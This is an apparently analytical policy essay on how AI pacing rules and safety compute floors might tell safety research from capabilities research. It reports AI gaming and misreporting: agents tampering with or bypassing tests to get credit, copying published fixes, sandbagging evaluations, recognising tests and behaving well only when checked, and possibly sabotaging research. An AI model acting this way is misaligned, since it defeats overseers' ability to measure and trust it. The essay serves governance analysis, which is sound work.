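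Another approach is to list what is restricted and leave everything else free. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does this in a draft treaty. The draft restricts better training methods for general-purpose AI, training methods that would escape monitoring, and improvements in AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays free if it doesn't advance general abilities. The coding method is a training method, but the treaty covers it only if it would "significantly" increase capabilities or make training dramatically cheaper, so deciding whether it is restricted still requires an effect test.

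A developer can game a list of exempt research topics by relabelling its work. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a 1992 American law that put royalties on equipment for copying digital music, but did not count anything stored on a computer's hard drive as a digital recording. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court ruled for the maker, although it recognised that any device could now escape the law by passing the music through a computer. A developer could likewise train a model in programming as usual and call it a "study of reward hacking". The law was obsolete within six years, and a list of AI research topics might not last that long. Scher and colleagues would therefore have a research controls division interpret and change the categories.

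### Effect

In an effect test, the classifying body compares how capable the developer's models are with and without the work. The work passes if the difference is below a set limit. The best evidence is a pair of training runs that differ only in the method under study, so the body has only forecasts until the experiment is done.

The choice of comparison can decide the case. Wu and Tang also trained Phi-4-mini with the tests locked, so that it couldn't tamper with them. Their results allow three comparisons:

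| Comparison | Solved without the method | Solved with the method | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests open in both runs | 1.2% | 12.0% | +10.8 |
| Tests locked in both runs | 15.2% | 15.0% | −0.2 |
| Tests locked without the method, open with it | 15.2% | 12.0% | −3.2 |

If the limit were five points, the method would fail on the first comparison and pass on the other two. The method should be compared with what the developer would otherwise have done, which here would surely have been to lock the tests. Wu and Tang acknowledge that this is simpler than their method. Other kinds of cheating are harder to prevent. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a recent model, describes agents that were supposed to repair a program but found the published repair and copied it. A developer can cut off internet access during training, but this is harder than locking a test file, and it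 is less obvious what the developer would have done without a new training method.

An effect test doesn't require any benefit to safety, so a pointless project passes. That does little harm under an exemption, but the test is useless on its own for a safety compute floor, because a developer could fill the floor with pointless work. The test better suits the proposal by Scher and colleagues, who want to halt progress towards superintelligence. They would restrict only research that would "materially advance" it or undermine verification, so they don't need to define safety research.

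Developers can game the measurement by choosing a flattering comparison, by testing skills that the method doesn't affect, or by making a model do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. AI Futures Project expects that companies might try sandbagging on tests of AI research skills. It thinks auditors could probably catch them by training the model on such tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems review the company's research for signs that the model was trained to underperform.

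A fixed limit also goes out of date. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million operations a second. By the end of 2000 it had raised the threshold six times, to 85 billion, and buyers could link cheap computers into clusters more powerful than most supercomputers. Research projects that each fall below the limit can add up in the same way, so an effect test also needs a limit on their combined effect.

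### Differential effect

An effect test rules out a project that advances capabilities slightly more than the test allows, even if the project would greatly improve safety. A differential test would allow it, but only if someone can compare the safety and capabilities gains on one scale.

Time could serve as that scale. In the earlier example, dangerous capabilities are two years away and adequate safeguards are three. If a project brings the safeguards *s* months closer and the dangerous capabilities *c* months closer, it passes when *s* is greater than *c*. With *s* = 4 and *c* = 1, the dangerous period without safeguards shrinks from twelve months to nine. But a project with *s* = 10 and *c* = 8 also passes, even though it brings the danger eight months closer. Anyone who also wants a slowdown for other reasons, such as time for public debate, should set a limit on *c*.

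Nobody can measure *s* and *c* to the month, so in practice a classifying body would have to use test scores. With the tests open, the coding method reduced cheating by 75 points and increased problem solving by about 11. There is no agreed way to weigh a point of cheating against a point of problem solving, so the larger number doesn't establish that the method passes. With the tests locked, the model hardly learned to cheat, with or without the method. When the researchers later gave it the chance, it cheated 2.5% of the time without the method and 2.7% with it. So the comparison on which the method passes the effect test is also one in which it has no safety benefit.

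A developer that may choose its own safety measure will choose one that rises with general capability. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the common safety benchmarks do. The classifying body should therefore choose the measures. But even good metrics get worse when people optimise for them, and replacing each failing test with a better one is always a step behind, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* points out. The article calls for oversight that can detect when its own instruments stop working. One way to do this would be to keep some safety tests secret from developers. If scores rose only on the public tests, those tests would no longer be reliable.

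The differential test takes the longest to produce a result, because the safety gain may depend on how well a method works on models that don't exist yet.

### Use

Under a use test, a developer may do the research if it keeps the results out of its products and its next model, either for a fixed period or until a regulator approves their use. Deciding whether to allow the research is easy, since the developer only has to accept this condition. Evidence of whether the developer complied comes later, from the records of code changes, training data and training methods for the next model.

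The test addresses a real way that safety research can advance capabilities. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that developers may be able to repurpose safety advances to make a system more suitable for deployment. But the coding method fails the test as soon as developers use it to fix a model. The team behind MiMo-V2.6 noticed early on that the model tended to cheat, turned those cases into training examples, and trained the model on them. A strict use test would have stopped the team from correcting a fault it had already found. An exception for safety fixes would help, but someone would then have to decide what counts as a safety fix.

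The condition works better for research that mainly produces knowledge, such as a study of how often agents cheat or an experiment with deliberately misaligned models. Even there, enforcement has limits, because researchers remember what worked, and a colleague can rebuild a method from a conversation and present it as a new idea. Knowing what failed is also valuable, and using that knowledge leaves no trace in the next model. The condition also has to cover internal tools, because a developer could use the results in an internal agent that writes training code, which is neither a product nor the next model.

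Knowing more about the coding method would not make the five verdicts agree, because the tests are based on different things: the team's intentions, the description of the work, the change in the model and what the developer does with the results. The same change in behaviour makes the agent both honest and useful, so no test can allow one benefit while excluding the other.

### Keeping a rule close to its aim

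*The Governance Misspecification Problem* lists several remedies for rules that drift away from their purpose. Legislators can avoid proxies where a direct rule would work, state the purpose in the text, review the rule regularly and update it quickly.

A statement of purpose helps when someone complies with a rule's wording but defeats its aim. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, which the wording allowed. A pacing law could require the classifying body to refuse an exemption whenever a project fits the definition of safety research but would clearly speed up dangerous capabilities. According to the article, there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work, though they have mattered in some important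 court decisions. The article also finds that agencies often treat periodic reviews as a formality.

Updating the rules may be the hardest part. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling them there until the government closed the loophole in October 2023. The article treats this as an encouraging example of willingness to update rules quickly, but a one-year delay would outlast four consecutive 90-day waiting periods. A classifying body that can change its own list would react faster, but developers could no longer be sure that a project exempt today would still be exempt next month.

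People can also follow a proxy too faithfully. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) cites US guidance that companies should hire protected groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the majority. If a company builds this figure into an algorithm, the result may resemble a quota. A safety compute floor could fail similarly if a developer devoted exactly the required share to whatever qualified most easily and stopped asking whether the work made anything safer.

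### What the rule classifies

The classifying body also needs to know whether it is judging projects, computing jobs, researchers' time or individual uses of a model.

The project is the obvious unit for a purpose test, because developers plan and fund research by project and write down their reasons. But developers also decide where one project ends and the next begins, so they can put a large capabilities effort inside a modest safety project.

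A computing job is a single run on a set of chips. The developer's systems log its length and size automatically, which makes it a convenient unit for a compute floor, but the log doesn't record the job's purpose. IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their compute among the first stage of training, reinforcement learning, other later training, other research and service to customers. This breakdown would have many uses, but it would put the coding method under reinforcement learning, along with runs that only make agents better programmers.

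Counting researchers' time would give credit to theoretical work that needs few chips. However, one person can do both safety and capabilities research in a day, and staff hours become a worse measure of where effort goes as AI agents do more of the work.

A waiting period restricts what people do with a new model, so the natural unit to classify is each use of it. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell from a model's activity whether it is helping with AI research. It is harder to decide whether that research is for safety. A request to make a training script run faster looks the same whether the project is for safety or capabilities, and a developer could divide a capabilities project into hundreds of requests that all look harmless. One solution is for the classifying body to approve projects, and for every job and every session with the model to carry the label of an approved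 project. Inspectors can then pick sessions at random and check that they belong to the project on the label.

### Mixed projects

Suppose a project uses 10% of a developer's compute, with six percentage points serving safety and four serving capabilities. An all-or-nothing rule that accepts any project that is mostly safety research exempts all ten points, four of them wrongly. If the rule accepts only pure safety research, it exempts none and wrongly refuses six. Apportionment exempts exactly the six points that serve safety.

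Apportionment also removes the incentive to bundle capabilities work with safety work. If a project only has to be mostly safety research, a developer can add 49 units of capabilities work to 51 units of safety work and get all 100 accepted. Under apportionment, only the 51 units are accepted. The developer may still exaggerate the safety share, but overstating it by ten percentage points gets only an extra tenth of the project accepted, rather than all of it.

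The coding method doesn't divide as neatly, because the same training steps produce both the honesty and the skill. A split of 60 to 40 would have to rest on a convention, such as the relative size of the two gains. Apportionment also suits a compute floor better than a waiting period, since a team either has access to the new model or doesn't. A classifying body could instead divide the work into stages, for example by letting the team use the model to study cheating but refusing permission to train the next agent with the results. Scher and colleagues divide restricted research into prohibited work and "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring. They also suggest embedding auditors in projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research.

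### Letting auditors estimate the gain

AI Futures Project describes an option that depends less on the initial decision about what counts as safety research. Auditors would check that the compute under a safety floor goes to safety research. They would also estimate how much the developer would gain by using any capabilities insights from that research in its frontier models. The regulator would then adjust the floor based on that estimate. The group's best guess is that compulsory publication would work better, but it considers this option competitive.

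The auditors would still need a purpose or subject test to check where the compute goes. But a project with some spillover could count as safety research, because the estimate would account for the spillover.

The group doesn't say whether a large spillover should raise the safety floor or lower it. Either could make sense, depending on where the compute would otherwise go. In its example, 70% of compute serves customers, 25% goes to safety and 5% to capabilities, and the spillover from safety research raises the effective capabilities share to 10%. Suppose auditors find that the spillover is twice as large, so that each point of safety compute advances capabilities as much as 0.4 points of direct capabilities compute. The effective share is then 5 + 0.4 × 25 = 15%. The regulator could halve the safety floor and give the freed compute to customers, which would bring the share back to 10%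 but also halve the safety research. Or it could raise the floor to 30% and leave nothing for direct capabilities work, which would bring the share to 0.4 × 30 = 12% with more safety research than before. Moving compute from capabilities to safety slows capabilities as long as a point of safety compute advances them less than a point used on them directly.

The test depends on an estimate that auditors could easily get badly wrong. An auditor who had extrapolated from the small models in Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment would have greatly overestimated the gain on a production model. If an insight works only at large scale, the same method would underestimate the gain. The developer is best placed to make the estimate, but it has an interest in whichever figure leaves it more freedom. For its publication rule, AI Futures Project would start with a floor of about 5%, low enough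 that little would be lost if all of it went to capabilities. Starting equally low here would give auditors time to compare their estimates with what happened.

### Before the work and after it

A classifying body can apply the subject test on the day an application arrives. The purpose test takes longer, because someone has to read plans and talk to the team, but the body can also apply it before the work begins. Both verdicts depend largely on what the developer says it will do. The effect and differential tests depend on results, so the body can reach a firm verdict only after the work is done. Applying them earlier requires a forecast, and Ren and colleagues' results are a reason to distrust it. Under the use test, the developer accepts the condition before the work begins, and inspectors find out whether it complied when it builds its next model.

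A compute floor can be enforced with tests that give results only after the research is done. If a year-end audit finds that a fifth of the reported safety compute went to capabilities, the regulator can make the developer make up the shortfall the following year. But a waiting period of 60 to 90 days may be over before anyone has measured the effect of an exempt project, and no penalty can make a developer forget a cheaper way to train models. Exemptions from a waiting period therefore have to be decided at the start, based on the project's purpose and subject, and on the condition that the results stay out of the next model until someone has measured their effect.

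## Rules that avoid having to draw the line

None of these tests makes mixed research easy to classify. Some proposals therefore base their rules on things that are easier to observe than a project's purpose, such as how much compute serves paying customers, whether results are public, or how old a model is. The most detailed proposal, a set of draft rules that AI Futures Project published in August 2026, relies mainly on two minimum shares of compute. Auditors could check these without having to distinguish finely between safety and capabilities research.

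### Two minimum shares

Under the first minimum, a developer would have to use, say, 70% of its compute to run existing models for outside customers. It would keep earning money but have less compute for research. Contracts and invoices would help auditors check whether a computing job served someone outside the company. A developer could still cheat by paying another firm to run the developer's model on thousands of practice problems and send back the graded answers, which are ready-made training material. It could also train on records of its customers' sessions. The group would therefore have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data.

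The second minimum would reserve 25% of compute for safety research that the developer publishes. The remaining 5% could go to capabilities research. Regulators would measure the capabilities of all models, including those not yet released, and could change the percentages in response.

For the safety share, auditors would enforce publication instead of a detailed definition of safety research. The group is unsure of the best design, but its current favourite works like this:

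1. The safety minimum starts at about 5%.
2. The developer publishes the results of every job in this share. It also publishes the code, apart from agreed exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
3. A safety team that wants to hide more can appeal to the auditors, who rule case by case. They see the complete records and have instructions to make sure that any capabilities progress comes out.
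4. Regulators adjust these rules until the research seems to produce safety progress without too much capabilities progress. Then they raise the minimum, for example to 25%.

### The incentive argument

According to the group, a developer that did capabilities research in the published share would bear the whole cost of the compute and share the benefit with all its competitors. This argument needs four premises:

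1. The developer pays for the compute.
2. Publication gives rivals the results as fully, and almost as soon, as the developer gets them.
3. Rivals can use the results as well as the developer can.
4. Developers do capabilities research to get ahead of rivals, and lose interest if everyone gains equally.

The first premise is true but supports the argument less than it seems to. Since the minimum is compulsory, the developer pays for the compute whatever it studies. It is choosing between publishing safety research and publishing capabilities research, and a cheaper way to train models helps a company even if its rivals have it too.

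Redactions, anything a team learns but doesn't write down, and any delay before rivals read and understand the results all weaken the second premise. The third premise is doubtful for the largest companies, because a method that only helps in enormous training runs is of little use to a competitor with few chips.

The industry's history counts against the fourth premise. IFP notes that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training and data in 2020, and that Google published detailed research in 2022 on how capabilities grow with compute and data. Both companies had paid for capabilities research and then shared it. But they have since become much more secretive, which suggests that they now expect to lose a lot by sharing.

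Publication probably makes relabelling much less attractive but doesn't remove the motive. If a developer relabels work anyway, publication spreads the gain. If a method makes training 10% cheaper, its inventor has no lead once everyone has it, but the whole industry gets the saving.

The group adds that publication would make egregious violations easy to notice, such as a developer filing faster chip code under safety research. But this helps only if the rule also defines safety research in some way, because the chip code would comply with a rule that required only publication. If the rule does include a definition, someone has to judge the flagrant cases, even if nobody has to judge the close ones. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) likes the idea of a safety minimum but sees "obvious problems pinning down what that means".

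### How much capabilities research gets through

AI Futures Project assumes that each percentage point of compute spent on safety research advances capabilities as much as 0.2 points spent on capabilities research. A developer that spends 5% of its compute on capabilities and 25% on safety therefore has an effective capabilities share of 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 10%, half of which comes from safety research. A developer that gave 90% of its compute to customers and 10% to capabilities, with no safety research, would have the same effective share.

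The true spillover could be quite different, so the table gives the effective capabilities share for several values of spillover, assuming that 70% of compute serves customers and the developer uses everything outside the safety minimum for capabilities.

| Capability gain per point of safety compute | Safety minimum of 5% | Safety minimum of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 10% |
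| 0.4 | 27% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

The bottom row also describes a developer that relabels everything. Its effective share is 30%, all the compute that customers don't use, and can't go higher unless safety research advances capabilities more than capabilities research does. The customer minimum therefore limits the damage if the safety minimum fails completely. The table also supports starting low, because with a safety minimum of 5% the best and worst cases are only five points apart, so regulators can test the publication rules at little risk. At that stage, though, nearly all of the slowdown comes from the customer minimum.

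Publishing safety research could increase the spillover, because each developer would learn from its rivals' research as well as its own. If three equal developers each produced 5 points of spillover and none of it overlapped, each would have an effective share of 5 + 3 × 5 = 20%. In practice much of it would overlap. The group doesn't explain whether its 5 points include what a developer learns from others.

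These percentages also don't translate directly into speed. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, points out that each further step in capability takes several times more compute. Giving up a large share of compute therefore slows a developer less than one might expect.

### What publication costs

Published experiments can reveal how a developer builds its products. If the rule required publishing every line of code and every intermediate result, developers might keep their production code and algorithms out of safety experiments, as AI Futures Project acknowledges. Researchers would then work on simplified stand-ins, and their findings might not apply to production models. This is a serious worry because one of the best methods in Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments produced almost no improvement in a production model.

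The redactions should reduce this problem, but they bring back some of the judgment that publication was supposed to replace. Suppose a team wants to test a new monitor on the developer's latest model and to hide how the developer trained that model. The auditors must make sure that capabilities progress is published, so they have to decide whether the training method contains any. Wrongly allowing the redaction would let the developer keep that progress private, while wrongly refusing it might lead the team to use an older model or drop the project. These errors have much the same effects as wrongly granting or refusing an exemption, but they should be rarer because the auditors only have to rule when a team asks for secrecy.

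Foreign companies could also read the publications without being bound by the rules. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, and ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work. Much of that difference comes from distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, but theft and published techniques also contribute. Publishing production methods would presumably shrink the American lead further. It wouldn't give Chinese companies more chips, though, and the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones.

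IFP wants developers to voluntarily publish far more about their research, but it thinks some cutting-edge breakthroughs unknown to foreign companies may be unsuitable for publication. This could be a good compromise for informing the public. It wouldn't replace classifying research as safety or capabilities, because a developer that relabels capabilities research as safety is hoping for the kind of breakthrough that could go unpublished.

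Some safety findings are dangerous to publish no matter who reads them. Hacking evaluations can turn up real flaws in widely used software, and research on jailbreaks produces working jailbreaks. Publication could be delayed until someone has fixed the flaw, but that would give the developer a head start on whatever else the results contain. A technique that made models better at finding such flaws would be especially difficult for auditors, because it would be both dangerous to publish and the kind of capabilities progress they are supposed to get published.

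Publication can also spoil the tests. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents carried on partly because they had read a public description of the test they were taking. A model that has read how researchers check for deception may learn to behave well only when it recognises the check. If developers had no way to keep results private, they might also avoid studies that could embarrass them, such as a thorough search for misbehaviour in their own models.

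### Donated compute

A developer could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside AI safety nonprofits. An organisation with no frontier model to improve has little reason to pass off capabilities research as safety research, and it can do its work without learning the developer's production methods. AI Futures Project credits Evan Hubinger of Anthropic with inspiring the proposal.

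For the same reason, its work may be less relevant. Many important experiments need the newest models and details of their training, which developers rarely share. A quarter of a frontier developer's compute is also probably far more than existing nonprofits could use well.

Someone would still have to decide which organisations qualify. This is a smaller task than classifying projects, because an approval can last for years and an organisation has a public record to examine. But that record does not guarantee what the organisation will do later. OpenAI, for example, began as a nonprofit with a mission to develop AI safely. And if developers choose among the approved organisations, they can favour those whose research is useful to them.

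### Limits on the models that assist research

Amodei's proposed waiting period has an exception for safety work. AI Futures Project considers a longer waiting period, under which only AIs that finished training at least nine months earlier could carry out or assist AI research of any kind. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game.

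This rule would slow development most if each generation of models greatly sped up work on the next. People who doubt that this will happen would expect little delay, so they could accept the rule more easily. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get new models before the developer's researchers could use them for AI research, which would give society more time to react.

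Without exemptions, however, safety researchers would have to use old models to help study and supervise new ones. Claude Sonnet 5 could have improved the behaviour of the early Claude Opus 4.8 only if Sonnet 5's training had ended nine months before. The permitted assistants would lag further behind the models they helped to oversee as progress sped up, so the rule would hamper safety research most when progress is fast, which is the situation it is designed for.

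Auditors would also have to decide what counts as assisting AI research. A model that repairs payroll software is not assisting it, but one that repairs the software for scheduling training runs probably is. Auditors would also need a date for the end of training, which is unclear for a model that its developer keeps updating.

The group suggests one way to combine the two approaches. A developer would have a published safety share and could not do AI safety research with the rest of its compute. Inspectors could then go by which share a job belonged to, without judging its purpose, but this arrangement would also have the problems of publication.

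### Regimes without an exemption

The simplest option in the August proposal is a temporary pause in which a developer uses its compute only to serve outside customers and leaves the rest idle. AI Futures Project treats this option as a stopgap. It would prefer to let some safety research continue, but expects that this would complicate the pause because safety research is hard to distinguish from capabilities research.

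In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes a milder version for long-term use. It would cap the compute each company uses for all internal research, with a progressive tax below the cap and a separate limit on single training runs. The proposal has no exemption for safety research.

Such a cap slows safety research along with everything else, so safeguards that would have come too late without it would still come too late. They could fall further behind, because a company with a fixed research budget may cut the work that earns it the least. To counter this, felipecalerof would raise the cap for companies with an approved safety case, a structured argument that they can manage faster progress. This would reward successful safety research regardless of how it is labelled, but regulators would have to judge whether the argument was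 sound.

They would also have to judge what counts as research. felipecalerof mentions two unclear cases: producing artificial training data and using models in departments such as finance. The proposed principle counts any compute the company controls whose outputs benefit research in some way. A dishonest developer could still report research as inference, though a large training run would be harder to disguise.

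In the long run, AI Futures Project would prefer a regime that limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below, say, 1% a month. Nobody would need to classify projects by purpose, and a company could speed up when it had good evidence of safety. But the estimates would be subjective, and companies would press the assessors for low ones. The group also worries that such a rule would reward companies for low risk in the near term but not for alignment research that takes years to produce results.

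Scher and colleagues would accept a much broader halt. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and that limit. A run over the limit would be illegal even if it was meant to produce a safer model.

They doubt that using AI to automate alignment research would make a short pause sufficient, although such automation is the central hope in Carlsmith's case for restraint. Early systems may be unable to solve the alignment problem, more capable ones would be dangerous to build, and researchers may struggle to get trustworthy work out of either. Someone who shares these doubts loses less by restricting automated safety research along with other AI development. Yet the treaty also depends on alignment research, since one suggested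 condition for ending the halt is that the field has solved alignment problems consistently over several years. Much of that research would have to continue on existing models and small training runs, and the treaty's research controls division would have to decide when it came too close to restricted work.

### Publishing all research

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A", takes publication much further. In it, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they do this through slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and a wider spread of power among companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Rodriguez and Cox that companies should publish basically everything about how they train models and what happens in their research clusters, but that serving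 customers was different.

In Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee examines the idea of making developers' research public. Roughly, anyone could see whatever a developer's researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Customer data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would stay private. Since safety and capabilities research would both be public, a developer could not keep either secret by relabelling it as the other. Regulators could also manage with vaguer rules, because experts at rival companies would see any work that broke the spirit of a rule and could object at once.

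The objections to publishing safety research apply more strongly to publishing all research. Companies would lose very valuable secrets, and the United States would lose a large part of its lead. AI Futures Project accepts that full publication makes less sense for one country acting alone than as part of an international agreement, so its domestic proposal covers only safety research.

Even with such an agreement, people outside it could use published research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, people could eventually train dangerous models on hardware too small to monitor, so their treaty forbids the publication of prohibited research. The two plans differ partly over whether the greater danger is secret projects that benefit from published methods or official projects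 that too few outsiders can examine.

Under full publication, someone would still have to decide which research is too dangerous to continue. If one country dislikes what another is doing, the AI Futures Project team writes, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". The negotiators would have to weigh safety gains against capability gains, much as in the differential test, but everyone could see the evidence. The METR employee would welcome this arrangement but expects that the world will most likely have to settle for a more limited one based on third-party audits.

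## What happens when developers define the exemption themselves

Third-party audits of research are still mostly a plan, so developers decide for themselves which of their work counts as safety research. Since 30 November 2026, at least one developer has had a rule that depends on that decision. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would adopt a short waiting period for its own models "as an experiment".

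### Anthropic's 14 days

For "the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic promises not to apply that model "to research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The mathematician Häggström (2026) quotes this promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches.

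Amodei's concern is what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He points out that developers have used models for years to write code that filters data or speeds up the calculations on their chips, and he wants a principled line somewhere between these uses and the full version. A waiting period draws that line by date. The new model may do any of these jobs after two weeks, so nobody has to decide how much automation is too much. The exemption, however, requires someone to decide what each piece of research is for.

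Amodei proposes a law with a restriction of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially, but its wording differs slightly from Anthropic's own rule. During that period, a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not "be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". Anthropic's rule depends on the aim of the research, while the proposed law could also cover research that raises capabilities by accident. Anthropic's rule would allow a project to stop coding agents from cheating even if it also made them better programmers, but the law might forbid it unless the exception for safety work applied. No bill settles the matter yet, and Tech Trenches notes that Amodei names no text, sponsor or committee for the speed limit.

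Most critics have objected to the length of the wait. Häggström calculates that if Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control, and no progress happens during the waits, six 14-day waits would gain 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should accept any delay it can get, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) instead assumes that research continues during the waits. It uses AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI speeds up its own development to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei responds in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that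 Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting on its successor at once.

Much less of the criticism concerns who applies the rule, which is currently Anthropic. The company decides whether a model advances the frontier, when training has ended and what a project is aimed at. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests in the essay that an evaluator could judge the line between capabilities and safety work, but does not say who will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model, or publish the record. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that METR, SecureBio and Accenture already have people inside the company with "employee-like access". They might notice a breach, but Anthropic does not appear to have asked any of them to look for one or given them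 a say over the exemption. Amodei describes the company's measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise later.

### Why a developer might classify badly

One argument against letting developers classify their own research is that they have a stake in the result. A company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out. Gould and Bostock's model gives a rough idea of how much time a developer could gain. Ignoring a 14-day wait entirely would save it about five weeks on the way to superintelligence, and ignoring a 60-day wait would save about four months. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Relabelling a single project would gain only part of this time, but relabelling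 projects habitually could gain a company as much time as its entire lead.

Under a voluntary rule, though, a developer that finds the limit too burdensome can change the rule, which is easier than relabelling its work as safety research. Anthropic did this in February 2026. Its earlier policy had required it to pause the training of more powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company removed that requirement, arguing that the world could become less safe if responsible developers paused while careless ones went ahead. Developers could not change a law this way, so relabelling would become much more attractive. Even if Anthropic applies its 14-day rule scrupulously, that will therefore be weak evidence of how it, or a less willing company, would apply a compulsory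 wait of 90 days.

Developers also control most of what outsiders know. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Tech Trenches similarly complains that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for the postponed training run or will see the run begin.

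The blog's author nonetheless believes that Anthropic moved the date, because the company also disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law may therefore keep developers honest about some things, especially those a court can check against a log, such as the date training started. A claim that a project was aimed at safety is much harder to prove false. Documents written for regulators may also show little about how a company really decides. Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's AI safety law alongside its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that the company will prepare one submission for the law and another "for real" if it has to.

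Because so much research serves both safety and capabilities, a developer can misclassify projects without lying. Suppose there are 20 projects so unclear that even outside experts can only guess how to classify them, and ten are capabilities work. If the experts guess at random, they will wrongly exempt about five projects and wrongly refuse about five. A developer that always gives itself the benefit of the doubt will wrongly exempt ten and wrongly refuse none. Both get about ten projects wrong, but all of the developer's mistakes speed up capabilities. This is a decisive objection to self-classification only for people who fear fast progress more than a shortage of alignment research.

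Developers' behaviour when safety evidence is unclear suggests that the bias is real. 80,000 Hours reports that outside testers told OpenAI they could not establish whether its model Astra was safe, partly because Astra recognised about half of the tests as tests. OpenAI released it anyway. Releasing a model is different from classifying research, but in both cases a company with money at stake makes the decision when experts are uncertain.

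It also matters whether outsiders would notice if a developer changed its own definition. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety requirements, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* then reported that the company had dropped the promise. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and later that it did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The 2023 promise had also included detailed warning signs, which the new policy lacked. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention the removal of the promise, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

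A reporter could find this out because both versions of the policy were public. When a manager approves a project as safety research, there is usually no public document to compare the decision with. Outsiders can therefore monitor the rules fairly well, but they can hardly monitor individual decisions without access to the company's records.

### What can be said for self-classification

Developers understand their own work best. The team running an experiment knows whether it needs the newest model, and whether a method that works on a small model could work on a large one. An outside reviewer may need weeks to learn as much. Developers are also unlikely to reject their own good safety projects out of ignorance, or because a study of deceptive models sounds alarming.

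Some evidence suggests that a company will use extra time well. According to The Straits Times, Amodei says that the postponed training run let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't show how serious the issues were. The example also covers only the easy part of the problem, since fixing security holes is safety work by almost any definition.

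Speed is a better argument, especially when the period is only 14 days, because an outside body that took a week over each case would use up half of it. But training a frontier model takes weeks or months, and a team could apply for approval during that time. The exemption may also matter less than it seems to, because Anthropic's rule restricts what the new model is used for. Researchers who test the model, or look for signs of deception inside it, arguably don't need an exemption at all. They need one when they use the model as a research assistant. If Anthropic dropped the exemption for that use, safety teams would have to use the previous model for two weeks. That seems a small sacrifice for a rule that is much easier to check, though over 90 days the sacrifice would be considerable.

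Developers can also argue that every outside reader of their plans is another possible leak. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed its training run mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment, so it takes theft seriously. But according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it. The risk of leaks is a good reason to have few reviewers and vet them carefully, but a weaker reason to have none.

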